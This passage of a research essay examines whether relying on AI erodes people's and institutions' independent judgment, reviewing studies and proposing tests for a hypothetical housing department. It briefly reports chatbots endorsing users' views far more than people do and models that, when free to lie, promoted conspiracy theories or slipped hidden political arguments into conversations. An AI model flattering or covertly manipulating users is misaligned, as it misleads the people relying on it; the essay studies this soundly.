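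Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, and it is different from losing the ability to judge. A department could become better at analysing cases while caring less about what tenants or staff wanted, or it could lose its ability to judge while elected politicians still fully controlled it. Tests of officials' unaided skill would therefore be poor evidence for or against disempowerment.

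Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. They depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often organised against technologies or changed how they used them. The Dutch scandal supports this objection, since it brought down a government. But the families who lost their homes and savings knew that something had gone wrong. A slow decline in officials' judgment might have no such obvious victims, so opposition might come later, if at all.

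*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) estimates how long this process could take. It models institutions that use AI at least as capable as people and repeatedly shift resources from long-term analysis to visible crises. Experts leave, and the institution eventually lacks the resources to rebuild the expertise it lost. Human capacity passes the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with common safeguards such as ways to contest decisions. These numbers come from a simulation, not records of real institutions, so they depend on its assumptions and shouldn't serve as a forecast. The more useful point is that safeguards which rely on people challenging AI decisions will fail if nobody is still able to challenge them.

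### What a small agency could gain

Many public bodies never had much capacity for independent judgment. A town's housing department might have two officials and no economist. Suppose a landlords' association sends them a 60-page economic study arguing that a proposed limit on rent increases would reduce the supply of homes. They have no time to read the research, so they can accept the study, ignore it or pay a consultant. With an AI system, they could test the study's assumptions, look for contrary evidence and ask what tenants' groups elsewhere have argued.

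The original theory of cognitive capture was about regulators who absorbed the views of the firms they dealt with. An official who can get a second account of the facts from an AI system depends less on a lobbyist's. This helps most when the system draws on different sources from the lobbyist and the official can check some of its answers. Otherwise the official may come to depend on the AI company instead, or the system may repeat a study by the lobbyist's group because that study dominates the available material.

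The legal scholar Ryan Calo, whom Hartzog and Silbey cite, suggests that computer models could help policymakers compare costs and benefits and generate alternative rules, but he warns that such models can hide value judgments. Schmitz and Bryson, whom Hartzog and Silbey also cite, think AI can make a bureaucracy more transparent if particular people remain accountable, staff can verify that the system works, and agencies don't use it for tasks where it would undermine their legitimacy or long-term responsibilities. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that such conditions would survive pressure to save time and money.

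Some professionals do seem to choose carefully when to use AI. *The human side of generative artificial intelligence in business* (2026) used interviews, focus groups and digital diaries to study strategy consultants, who deliberately decided which tasks should involve AI. This shows that careful use is possible, but not how common it is or whether it protects skill. Consultants may also have more freedom to choose than an official who has to meet a quota of appeals.

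AI might also reduce the need for consultants. The tool Deloitte used to analyse code ran on a system that DEWR itself licensed and hosted. The department could probably have done part of that analysis with its own staff and kept what they learned, although it would still have needed an outsider for an independent verdict. Agencies with AI assistants could check their own contracts and records to see whether they spend less on consultants or rely less on lobbyists.

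Much depends on how managers use the time that AI saves. If a full check of a file takes an hour, the 20-person department could do eight full checks a day in the 520 minutes it saves. Those checks would catch some of the summaries' omissions and give newer staff practice at reading files. Managers could instead employ one fewer official, and the reported time savings would be the same either way.

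## How shared AI sources affect public judgment

When a housing department relies too heavily on AI summaries, the harm falls mostly on its own tenants. But voters who want to know whether limits on rent increases reduce the supply of homes may all ask one of a few popular chatbots, and so may the journalists and officials who would otherwise correct their mistakes. The public can then make worse decisions even if most people become better informed.

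### Why shared errors do not cancel out

Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question, such as whether a rent limit in a neighbouring city slowed down building there. Each person has a 60% chance of being right and decides alone. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k), for k = 51 to 101

If 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The voters' mistakes are scattered, so they largely cancel out, as the French mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. If all 101 people instead copy a single source that is right 60% of the time, each voter is as accurate as before, but they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right only 60% of the time.

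The table shows what happens when some people copy the source and the rest still decide alone.

| Voters who copy the source | Majority right, if the source is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if the source is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 11 | 91% | 98% |
| 21 | 71% | 93% |
| 51 or more | 60% | 90% |

Just 21 people copying the weaker source make the group much less accurate, because whenever that source is wrong, 51 of the other 80 voters have to be right to outvote them. Everyone who copies the better source becomes far more accurate, going from 60% to 90%, so nobody in the group would have a personal reason to stop, even though the group as a whole becomes less accurate.

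The example exaggerates the loss, since real voters have always shared newspapers, teachers and friends, so their judgments were never close to independent. A shared source can also help. If each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because a false rumour is going round, the majority of 101 independent voters will be right about 2% of the time. If they all copied a source that is right 60% of the time, the majority would be right 60% of the time. The effect of a shared source therefore depends largely on whether people's mistakes were scattered or already shared. On questions of value, such as how to weigh tenants' security against landlords' property rights, there may be no right answer for a majority to find, but a shared source could narrow the range of arguments the public considers.

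### How similar AI answers are

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how many different claims language models make about the same subject. They put 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics to 27 models, then used another model to split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. Their measure, which ecologists use to count species, is:

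diversity = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

Here p is the share of all claims that belong to one group. If a model makes four claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If one claim makes up 85% of what it writes and the other three make up 5% each, its diversity is only about 1.8, because a reader will seldom see those three.

Answers from most of the model families tested became more diverse between late 2022 and 2025, which is evidence against a steady trend towards uniformity. But every model's answers were still less diverse than the top 40 pages of a Google search on the same topic. Letting a model search the web before answering made its answers more varied. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. On topics specific to a country, what the models had memorised matched the English Wikipedia more closely than the local-language one.

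The comparison slightly favors Google, because hardly anyone reads 40 pages. Someone who opens only the top result may see fewer claims than a chatbot would give. Diversity also doesn't measure accuracy, since a false claim adds to the count as much as a true one.

People who use AI also tend to produce more similar work. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some using ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories more highly, but those stories were more alike. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues found in 2025 that AI writing suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans. Similar writing is only weak evidence of similar political judgments. The autocomplete experiments are more relevant because the tool also changed people's opinions on the death penalty and other public issues.

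AI could also divide people. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* warns that personalised answers may leave a society with fewer shared facts, and cites research in which language models endorsed users' judgments about 45% more often than other people did. If a chatbot tells landlords that rent limits always fail and tells tenants that rent limits always work, its errors differ between the two groups but don't cancel out as scattered mistakes do, because they reinforce what each group already believed.

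*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that specialised AI systems would do less harm than general ones. It models a system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a combined version back to them. In the model, systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve what people learn, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. The speed of updating also affects learning, because a system that updates too quickly picks up beliefs it has just spread.

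### What people read and what they learn

An AI answer at the top of a search page gives people less reason to open the pages it draws on. A 2025 Pew Research Center analysis of the web browsing of 900 US adults found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, and on a source cited in the summary in 1% of those visits. On pages without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Google may show summaries mostly for questions that need only a short answer, so the summaries probably don't account for the whole difference. But the data come from March 2025, and Wright and colleagues note that web search has since moved further towards AI answers.

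People who read an AI summary instead of opening web pages may learn less. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested this in experiments with more than 10,000 participants, published in 2025. Participants learned about an everyday subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either AI summaries or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who used AI felt they had learned less deeply. Their advice was shorter and less original, and other people were less inclined to follow it. These differences appeared even when both groups received the same core facts, which suggests that people learn something from finding and combining sources themselves.

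The evidence on political facts is more favourable. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2025 that 13% of eligible UK voters had used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their vote around the 2024 general election. They then ran randomised trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues using either a chatbot or an internet search. Chatbot users became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by about as much as people who used internet search. The result held across several models, including when researchers instructed the model to be more persuasive.

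These findings are compatible, because recognising a true statement about immigration figures takes less understanding than advising somebody what to do about them. A voter can learn the right facts from a chatbot and still have little idea which of them people dispute, or why. Neither set of experiments asked people to make the case for a view they rejected, which would have come closer to testing independent judgment. The chatbots in the trials by Luettgau and colleagues were mostly accurate, but someone used to relying on a chatbot may do badly when it is wrong, as the puzzle experiments on cognitive surrender showed.

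### When fewer people add to shared knowledge

AI systems learn partly from what people have written for each other. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of new questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers publicly answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) accept this finding as evidence that fewer people now work through problems in public. They caution that some of the discussion may have moved to private chats and company wikis. Even so, strangers with the same problem cannot read answers given in a private chat.

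Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, build a mathematical model of how far such a decline could go. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how rent limits tend to affect building, and knowledge of the particular case, such as how much land a city has left. People learn both when they study a problem, but they benefit mainly from what they learn about their own case, while the general knowledge mostly helps others. AI gives people good advice on their own case, so they study less, and shared general knowledge starts to shrink.

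The stock of general knowledge changes from one period to the next as follows:

1 ÷ X(next) = 1 ÷ (X + λ × I × e) + Σ²

X is how precisely the community understands the subject, e is the effort each person puts into learning, λ is how much general knowledge that effort yields, and I is the number of people who pool what they learn. Σ² measures how fast changes in the world make old knowledge out of date. When general knowledge is poor, studying your own case is less useful, so people put in even less effort. Past a certain point, this can spiral until no general knowledge is left, which the paper calls knowledge collapse.

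General knowledge can collapse completely in the model only if people are extremely sensitive to the rewards of learning. The model sets the cost of effort e at e^α ÷ α, where α is greater than 1, and complete collapse is possible only if α is below 1.25. When effort is already low, it is proportional to the benefit of learning raised to the power 1 ÷ (α − 1). At α = 1.25 that power is 4, so halving the benefit would cut effort to a sixteenth. For collapse to be possible, someone who studied a subject for 16 hours a month would therefore have to drop to less than one hour when the benefit halved. At α = 2 they would drop to eight hours, and general knowledge would shrink without vanishing. A few casual learners may react as strongly as collapse requires, but people whose jobs depend on what they know seem unlikely to. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?*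 (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper, makes a similar point about professions with mandatory training.

Kallel and El Louadi call this sensitivity the model's pivotal unknown, because nobody has measured it. They also question the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and his co-authors mention AI's role in designing new proteins, and they show in an extension that if AI does produce some general knowledge, the stock no longer falls to zero, though it still declines unless AI can fully replace human effort. Full replacement would protect the knowledge, but not necessarily the public's ability to judge it. A country could have excellent AI-generated research on rent limits and very few people able to tell whether a particular study was any good.

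The model's results also depend heavily on the assumption that advice about a particular case is worthless to someone without general knowledge. This is often true for a doctor, but a patient who takes the right pill gets better without knowing any pharmacology. As AI systems give more complete advice, more people will be in the patient's position. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model treats every generation as identical people who make a single choice about effort. The model has no older people who could pass on what they know to younger ones, and Robbins argues that adding them would change the results about stability.

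*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) uses the same phrase for a different process, in which people keep learning but see a narrower range of ideas. In its simulation, people can learn either from the full range of what is known or, more cheaply, from an AI system that leaves out ideas far from the average. The simulation builds the public's view from the 100 most recent things anyone has learned. When the AI option is 20% cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth than when there is no discount. People can still pay for the full range if they think rare ideas are worth the price, so the outcome depends partly on whether they realise what they are missing.

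The figure of 2.3 comes from invented settings and is not a prediction about any real public. The cut-off is also stricter than in real models, because a chatbot will usually describe an unusual theory to anyone who asks about it by name, though people can't ask about a theory they have never heard of.

Societies have had similar fears before. Peterson mentions a twelfth-century Chinese scholar, Yeh Meng-te, who complained that printed books had made people stop memorising and comparing texts, and that errors spread as a result. Scholarship survived, and few people now would give up books to get those habits back. But scholars developed ways to check printed texts against each other, which required people with the ability to do so.

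*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues that explore when copying becomes harmful. They are based on Rogers' paradox, a result from cultural evolution research. Copying others takes less effort than learning for yourself, but a population with many copiers can end up no better off than one without any, because fewer people notice when the world changes. Adding an AI system that tracks the average belief does not resolve the paradox. The population does better if people who copy a wrong answer can tell that it has failed and then learn for themselves. Failure is easy to notice when a computer program crashes, but much harder to notice in a housing policy whose effects take ten years to appear.

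### Conversations that correct false beliefs

An accurate chatbot that millions consult could do a lot of good when many people already share a false belief. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people who believed in a conspiracy theory to explain their reasons to a chatbot, which replied with evidence against those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in follow-up work the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without offering counterevidence. This is encouraging because it suggests that people responded to the evidence and did not simply defer to a machine.

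Later work shows that a chatbot can also push people toward conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. When the model was free to lie, it substantially raised average belief if it argued for the theory and lowered it if it argued against. People who had talked to the version promoting the conspiracy also came away trusting AI more. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them at all. A later correction also reversed the harm. So the benefit depends heavily on choices the company running the chatbot makes, and most users cannot check them.

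Rani and colleagues asked whether such conversations teach people to spot false news for themselves. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items without the chatbot. The chatbot improved accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 percentage points. People who started with a wrong judgment changed it in 81% of conversations.

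None of this made them better at the task without help. At the start of the last session, before they used the chatbot, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval, a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). Accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last, a statistically significant drop that came almost entirely from people taking fake items for real.

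Rani and colleagues suggest that AI may damage people's ability to detect misinformation, but their study can't establish that. It had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom or a harder set of items could explain the fall in accuracy. More than a third of the original 105 participants dropped out or failed attention checks. The larger drop also came right after a long conversation with the chatbot, when people were probably tired, and accuracy had partly recovered by the start of the next session. It is safer to conclude that four weeks of corrections did not teach people to detect misinformation on their own.

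The study also favoured the chatbot, because the researchers had removed in advance the items it got wrong. About a quarter of participants (18 of 67) went from doubting the chatbot to crediting it with teaching them something. Like the Turkish students who practised with AI, they may have mistaken good results with the tool for an improvement of their own. A chatbot that asks guiding questions may work better. People who used one did somewhat better alone afterwards, but the researchers examined many correlations, and this one could easily be due to chance.

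### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A company that runs a popular chatbot could try to change public opinion by slipping arguments into unrelated conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They built their own chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it and then assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, but at the end, people in one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

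| Measure | Hidden argument, eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (95% interval) | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The hidden arguments had an effect barely distinguishable from zero, partly because people seldom came across them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The figure reached only 60% after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income heard more than twice as many arguments and were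 no more persuaded.

The comparison between 1 point and 21 is imperfect because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas many people in the other group had last heard an argument weeks earlier. In a separate test on the same platform, people discussed social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and the effect on their opinions fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations over three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would still be several times larger than the effect of the hidden arguments, but less than ten times.

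Surveys of real use also suggest that few chatbot conversations involve political argument. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million publicly available conversations, and most of it was practical, such as a request to explain a rule or draft a letter to an agency. However, the people in these datasets are not a representative sample, and a small share of conversations can involve a large share of voters. If a voter asks about an election in one of 200 chatbot conversations, only 0.5% of that person's conversations are about the election, but the voter still counts as someone who used a chatbot to look for election information. In 2024, 13% of eligible UK voters did so.

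In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the strong persuasion seen in experiments has not shown up in the real world at all. The experiment by Velez and colleagues supports part of this. It suggests that a company is unlikely to move opinion far on a single issue just by telling its chatbot to drop hints, at least within two months. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up. People who received the hints were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

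The result is much weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot directly about a political subject. In the autocomplete experiment on standardised tests, the bias was also hidden, yet opinions moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, about as far as in the open conversation here. Participants in both cases were thinking about the issue. Whether people are thinking about the subject when the influence reaches them seems to matter more than whether anyone tells them about the influence. A voter who asks for a summary of the arguments on rent limits is thinking about the subject, as is an official who reads such a summary every day.

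The experiment also measured people's opinions, not their ability to form them. Someone could keep the same view of basic income for eight weeks while losing the habit of looking things up. Another study, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, found that political conversations with AI made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days. A survey of which side people were on could easily miss this change. Lower confidence might be good for people who had been too sure, or it might make them more likely to accept the next answer they read.

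Finally, the experiment's hidden arguments pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, each away from their starting position, whereas a bias in a widely used chatbot would push everyone the same way. If such a bias moved 1% of voters from one side of a referendum to the other, the margin would change by two percentage points, which is enough to decide a close vote. The experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size.

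## What evidence would show a loss of independent judgment

Finding out whether people can still judge without an AI system requires testing them without it and comparing them with similar people who never used it. A poll can show that people's opinions changed, and a department's records can show that it decided more appeals, but neither measures how well people judge on their own.

### Five things to measure

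Suppose the housing department tests its officials on old appeals whose outcome clearly depended on a fact in the file. It tests them in the month it introduces AI summaries and again a year later. The scores in this example are invented.

| What the department measures | How | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aided performance | Appeals decided correctly with the summary | 78% | 88% |
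| Unaided performance | Appeals decided correctly from the file alone | 75% | 70% |
| Error detection | Planted errors that officials catch | 60% | 35% |
| Sensitivity to the frame | Gap in appeals allowed between readers of two fair summaries | 8 points | 20 points |
| Generating alternatives | Officials who can write a sound case for the side they rejected | 80% | 55% |

A typical evaluation would report only the first row, which improved, perhaps because the supplier released a better model. The officials got worse on every measure of what they do for themselves, including sensitivity to the frame, where a higher number is worse.

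The other four scores may not change together. An official might get slower at finding a letter in a long file but still argue both sides of an appeal well. Another might catch few errors because they have stopped looking. A lower unaided score is evidence of lost skill, and a lower catch rate means officials are accepting more errors. Cognitive capture, as defined earlier, would show up mainly in the last two rows, among people who use the system regularly.

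Experiments have already found differences between people's performance with AI and their performance without it. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found that AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated people on a work task, but a gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, also proposes measuring the organisation separately from its members, for example by checking whether it retains knowledge when staff leave.

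### Withdrawal tests

A withdrawal test, which measures how well people perform a task after AI is taken away, needs a comparison group that has not been using AI. People who lose a helpful tool will do worse than they did with it, even if they are no worse at the task without it than people who never used it.

The strongest workplace example so far is an experiment by the economist David Autor and six Google researchers. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the experiment followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. The researchers randomly assigned some of the lawyers an AI drafting tool, and independent attorneys scored the work without knowing who had used it. Drafts by lawyers with the tool scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90.

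All the lawyers then reviewed patent drafts without AI. According to the newsletter The Signal, those from the AI group still did better by an average of 0.32 standard deviations, which is the opposite of deskilling. Senior lawyers in that group were 0.45 standard deviations ahead. Juniors gained nothing on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly. In an interview for *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor warned young professionals about "the illusion of competence".

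The result for juniors is very uncertain. Only 24 took the unaided test, seven of whom had worked without AI, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. With groups that small, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way, so juniors could have lost or gained a great deal.

Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the study, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. The registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), also shows that the AI group received training in using the tool for patent work, so some of the later advantage could have come from the training. Google supplied the tool and paid for the experiment.

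The people most dependent on AI may avoid tests that take it away. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea to work for four days without language models. One student said she would not have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Another put tasks off until the study was over. A short test can therefore miss people who can't do the work without AI and misjudge people who are postponing it. Oh and colleagues interpret the disruption as a sign that people had reorganised their work around AI, not that they had lost skill.

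### Introducing AI in stages

If a department can't withhold a tool from anyone for long, it can introduce it to some teams before others. The effect on unaided skill is then:

effect = change among teams with AI − change among teams still waiting

If the unaided score falls from 75% to 70% in teams with AI, and from 75% to 74% in teams still waiting for it, the estimated effect is a loss of 4 percentage points. Comparing the two groups accounts for anything that affected everyone, such as a new eviction law or a harder test. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison group, so a busy winter could also explain its results.

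This design works badly if managers give the keenest teams the tool first, since those teams may already have been improving faster. Choosing the order at random avoids this. Staff in the waiting teams may also use a chatbot privately, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. And the comparison ends once every team has the tool, so a two-month rollout can't reveal a loss that takes two years to appear.

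### Outages and bans

When an AI system fails unexpectedly, researchers can see how all its users perform without it, not just those who would volunteer for a test. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes a company that gave about 1,300 of its 5,179 customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies. These agents resolved 14% more problems per hour. During outages, they still outperformed agents who had never had the assistant, so Brynjolfsson and Li conclude that it probably had not deskilled them.

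The details support the view that agents learned from the assistant. Agents who lost it after one month were hardly faster than before they had it, while those who lost it after three months were clearly faster. Only agents who had followed its suggestions closely improved. But the outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, and the researchers could measure only how long each chat took, not whether the agent solved the problem. Support agents also answer the same questions many times, and half of the chats concerned payroll, taxes or account access. Agents can memorise good answers to common questions, so the finding may not apply to officials, who have to read a new file for each tenant.

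Other outage studies show how much people rely on AI but not whether they have lost skill, since an investor who waits for ChatGPT to return may still be able to analyse a company without it. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes research by Lin Pengkai and colleagues on eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023. Trading volume fell by about 10%, starting roughly half an hour after each outage began. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found that trading by individual investors fell by 5.6% during outages, with no significant change in a placebo test.

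Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from 31 March 2023, and researchers disagree about how this affected Italian programmers. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that their output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered, probably because they spent those days getting round the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their code, although they closed fewer reported issues. Less experienced programmers became more productive. *Beyond Code* (2025) notes that the period studied was short.

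*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same Italian firms. Because both groups covered the same firms, a lack of news about those firms can't explain the difference. But analysts who issue fewer forecasts may be judging just as well.

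The ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's release, which is early for anyone to have lost a skill. A similar event now would be more informative, especially if an organisation had unaided scores from before it adopted AI. Riva and colleagues predict that teams will lose more during an outage if AI has replaced their own practice or documentation. The housing department could test this by comparing different teams' decisions on the day its system failed.

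### Planted errors and first answers

A seeded-error test should include omissions as well as false statements, because leaving out the landlord's letter is at least as serious as getting a date wrong. The department should also use closed cases, or remove the errors before anyone decides a real appeal.

The catch rate alone can mislead, because an official can raise it by distrusting everything. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries contain a planted error. One official flags 60% of the faulty summaries and 5% of the sound ones, catching 12 errors and raising 49 false alarms. Another flags 80% of the faulty summaries and 50% of the sound ones, catching 16 errors and raising 490 false alarms. The second official catches more errors but has shown little ability to tell good summaries from bad.

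Planting too many errors also changes what the test measures, since people check more carefully when they often find mistakes. A low catch rate could mean either that officials no longer check or that they no longer know how. To tell which, the department can give an official the full file and say that the summary contains an error. An official who then finds it quickly still has the skill but wasn't using it.

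Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, review the other common measures. The simplest is how often people agree with the AI, but this counts people who would have reached the same answer anyway. Researchers can avoid that by recording each person's answer before showing the AI's. They can then calculate how often people switch, or, for numerical answers, how far they move:

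weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If an official thinks a tenant needs 12 months to repay the arrears, the system suggests 20 and the official settles on 18, the official has moved 6 of the 8 months towards the system's figure. The weight of advice is therefore 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. A high weight is sensible if the system is usually closer to the truth, so the department also has to know how accurate the official and the system are.

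With little extra work, a department can keep a continuous record of unaided performance by having officials record their decisions in one case out of twenty before they see the AI summary. However, officials may put little effort into a first answer when they know that help is coming. Having to commit to an answer can also make people think harder than usual, in which case the test would underestimate how much they normally rely on the system.

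These measures work better for a number or a yes-or-no recommendation than for a page of text. Ibrahim and colleagues note that someone may accept a language model's argument but reject its recommendation, or absorb its framing gradually over a long conversation. They suggest comparing people's drafts from before and after consulting the model, and recording whether people open its sources. In the housing department, it would also help to ask officials, before and after they read the summary, which facts matter most.

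### Two fair summaries of the same file

The department can test how much an AI summary's framing sways officials by randomly giving each official one of two accurate summaries, which open with either the missed payments or the landlord's agreement to wait. If 62% of those who read about the agreement first allow the appeal, compared with 41% of the others, the order and selection of facts changed the result by 21 percentage points. A third group that reads the whole file can show which summary moves officials further from the decision they would reach without a summary.

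The department should decide whether both summaries are fair before anyone sees the results, perhaps by asking a tenants' adviser and a landlords' adviser to approve them. It should also report results for each file. If one summary makes officials more lenient on some files and harsher on others, the average gap may be close to zero even though the framing changed the decision in many cases.

A gap alone does not show capture, because even a good judge can weigh only the facts on the page. A gap that grew over months of AI use, compared with the gap in teams without AI, and persisted when officials could open the file would be more worrying. Detecting that growth requires a larger sample, because a study needs about four times as many answers to detect a 10-point change in a gap as to detect a 10-point gap.

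### Similar wording in official texts

Researchers could also look for the effects of AI in published documents. They might compare every pair of consultation reports from ten departments and see whether similarity rises faster among departments that adopted the same AI tool. Nobody has to take a test, and older reports show how similar the departments were before AI.

Similar wording has many innocent causes, such as a new template, a shared legal adviser or a plain-English campaign. It can even accompany learning. In the customer-support company, less skilled agents' messages became more like those of skilled agents, and agents who had followed the AI closely worked faster during AI outages. Similarity also depends on incentives. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment by Jo and Raghavan in which rewarding originality led people to copy fewer AI suggestions and write more varied texts,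 though still less varied than those of people without AI.

Comparing the reasons and options in the reports would be more informative than comparing their wording. If departments that used to propose different remedies for rent arrears all began to list the same three, the range of judgment would have narrowed, whatever the cause. But published documents cannot show whether the officials who wrote them could have thought of a fourth option unaided.

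### A design for a ministry

Suppose a national ministry handles eviction appeals in teams of eight and plans to introduce AI summaries. It mainly wants to know whether a year of using them lowers unaided accuracy from 75% to 70%.

Every official first takes an unaided test. A lottery then decides which teams get the system now and which wait a year. The lottery assigns whole teams because colleagues share cases, and an official without the system could easily read a neighbour's summaries. After a year, everyone takes another unaided test, before the summaries in the later tests can influence it. Shorter tests follow, with planted errors, alternative summaries and a written case for the side the official rejected.

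The ministry then needs to know how many officials to test. For two groups of independent answers, the usual formula gives:

answers per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250

If there is no real difference, the 1.96 limits the chance of finding one to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point fall. The terms in the second bracket measure how much right-or-wrong answers vary by chance.

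No ministry wants to test 2,500 officials on one file each, so it would give each official several files. But answers from one person are not independent, because a careful official tends to do well on all of them. Members of a team also resemble each other, since they share a manager and habits. To allow for this, the ministry multiplies the 1,250 by:

1 + (m − 1) × a + m × (k − 1) × b

Here m is the number of files per official and k is the number of officials per team. Two answers from the same official have correlation a, and answers from two different officials in the same team have correlation b. The table assumes that a is 0.10 and b is 0.02. A real ministry would estimate both from its first test.

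| Arrangement | Answers per group | Officials per group |
|---|---|---|
| One file per official, assigned individually | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 20 files per official, assigned individually | 3,625 | 182 |
| 20 files per official, assigned by team | 7,125 | 360 (45 teams) |
| 10 files per official, assigned by team | 4,125 | 416 (52 teams) |

Halving the test from 20 files to 10 means the ministry needs only seven more teams per group, because extra answers from the same people provide less and less new information. If each file is a short extract that takes half an hour, ten fit into a working day. The first test reduces the number of teams needed, because the ministry can use it to adjust for how teams differed before the AI arrived. If teams' first and second scores have a correlation of 0.6, the ministry needs about 33 teams per group instead of 52.

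By contrast, the 20-person housing department, with ten officials in each group and 20 files each, could reliably detect only a fall of about 22 points or more. To detect a fall of 5 points, small departments would have to pool their tests.

Nobody should answer the same file twice, because people remember cases. The ministry can prepare two sets of files and give half of each group set A first and the other half set B first. It should use as many different files as it can, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual case.

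Grading should be blind, because a grader who expects AI to weaken judgment might unintentionally mark down the people who used it. Before the test, experts agree on the correct decision for each file and the facts that support it. For written cases, the ministry removes names, dates and formatting, mixes answers from both groups and both tests, and has two people grade each answer.

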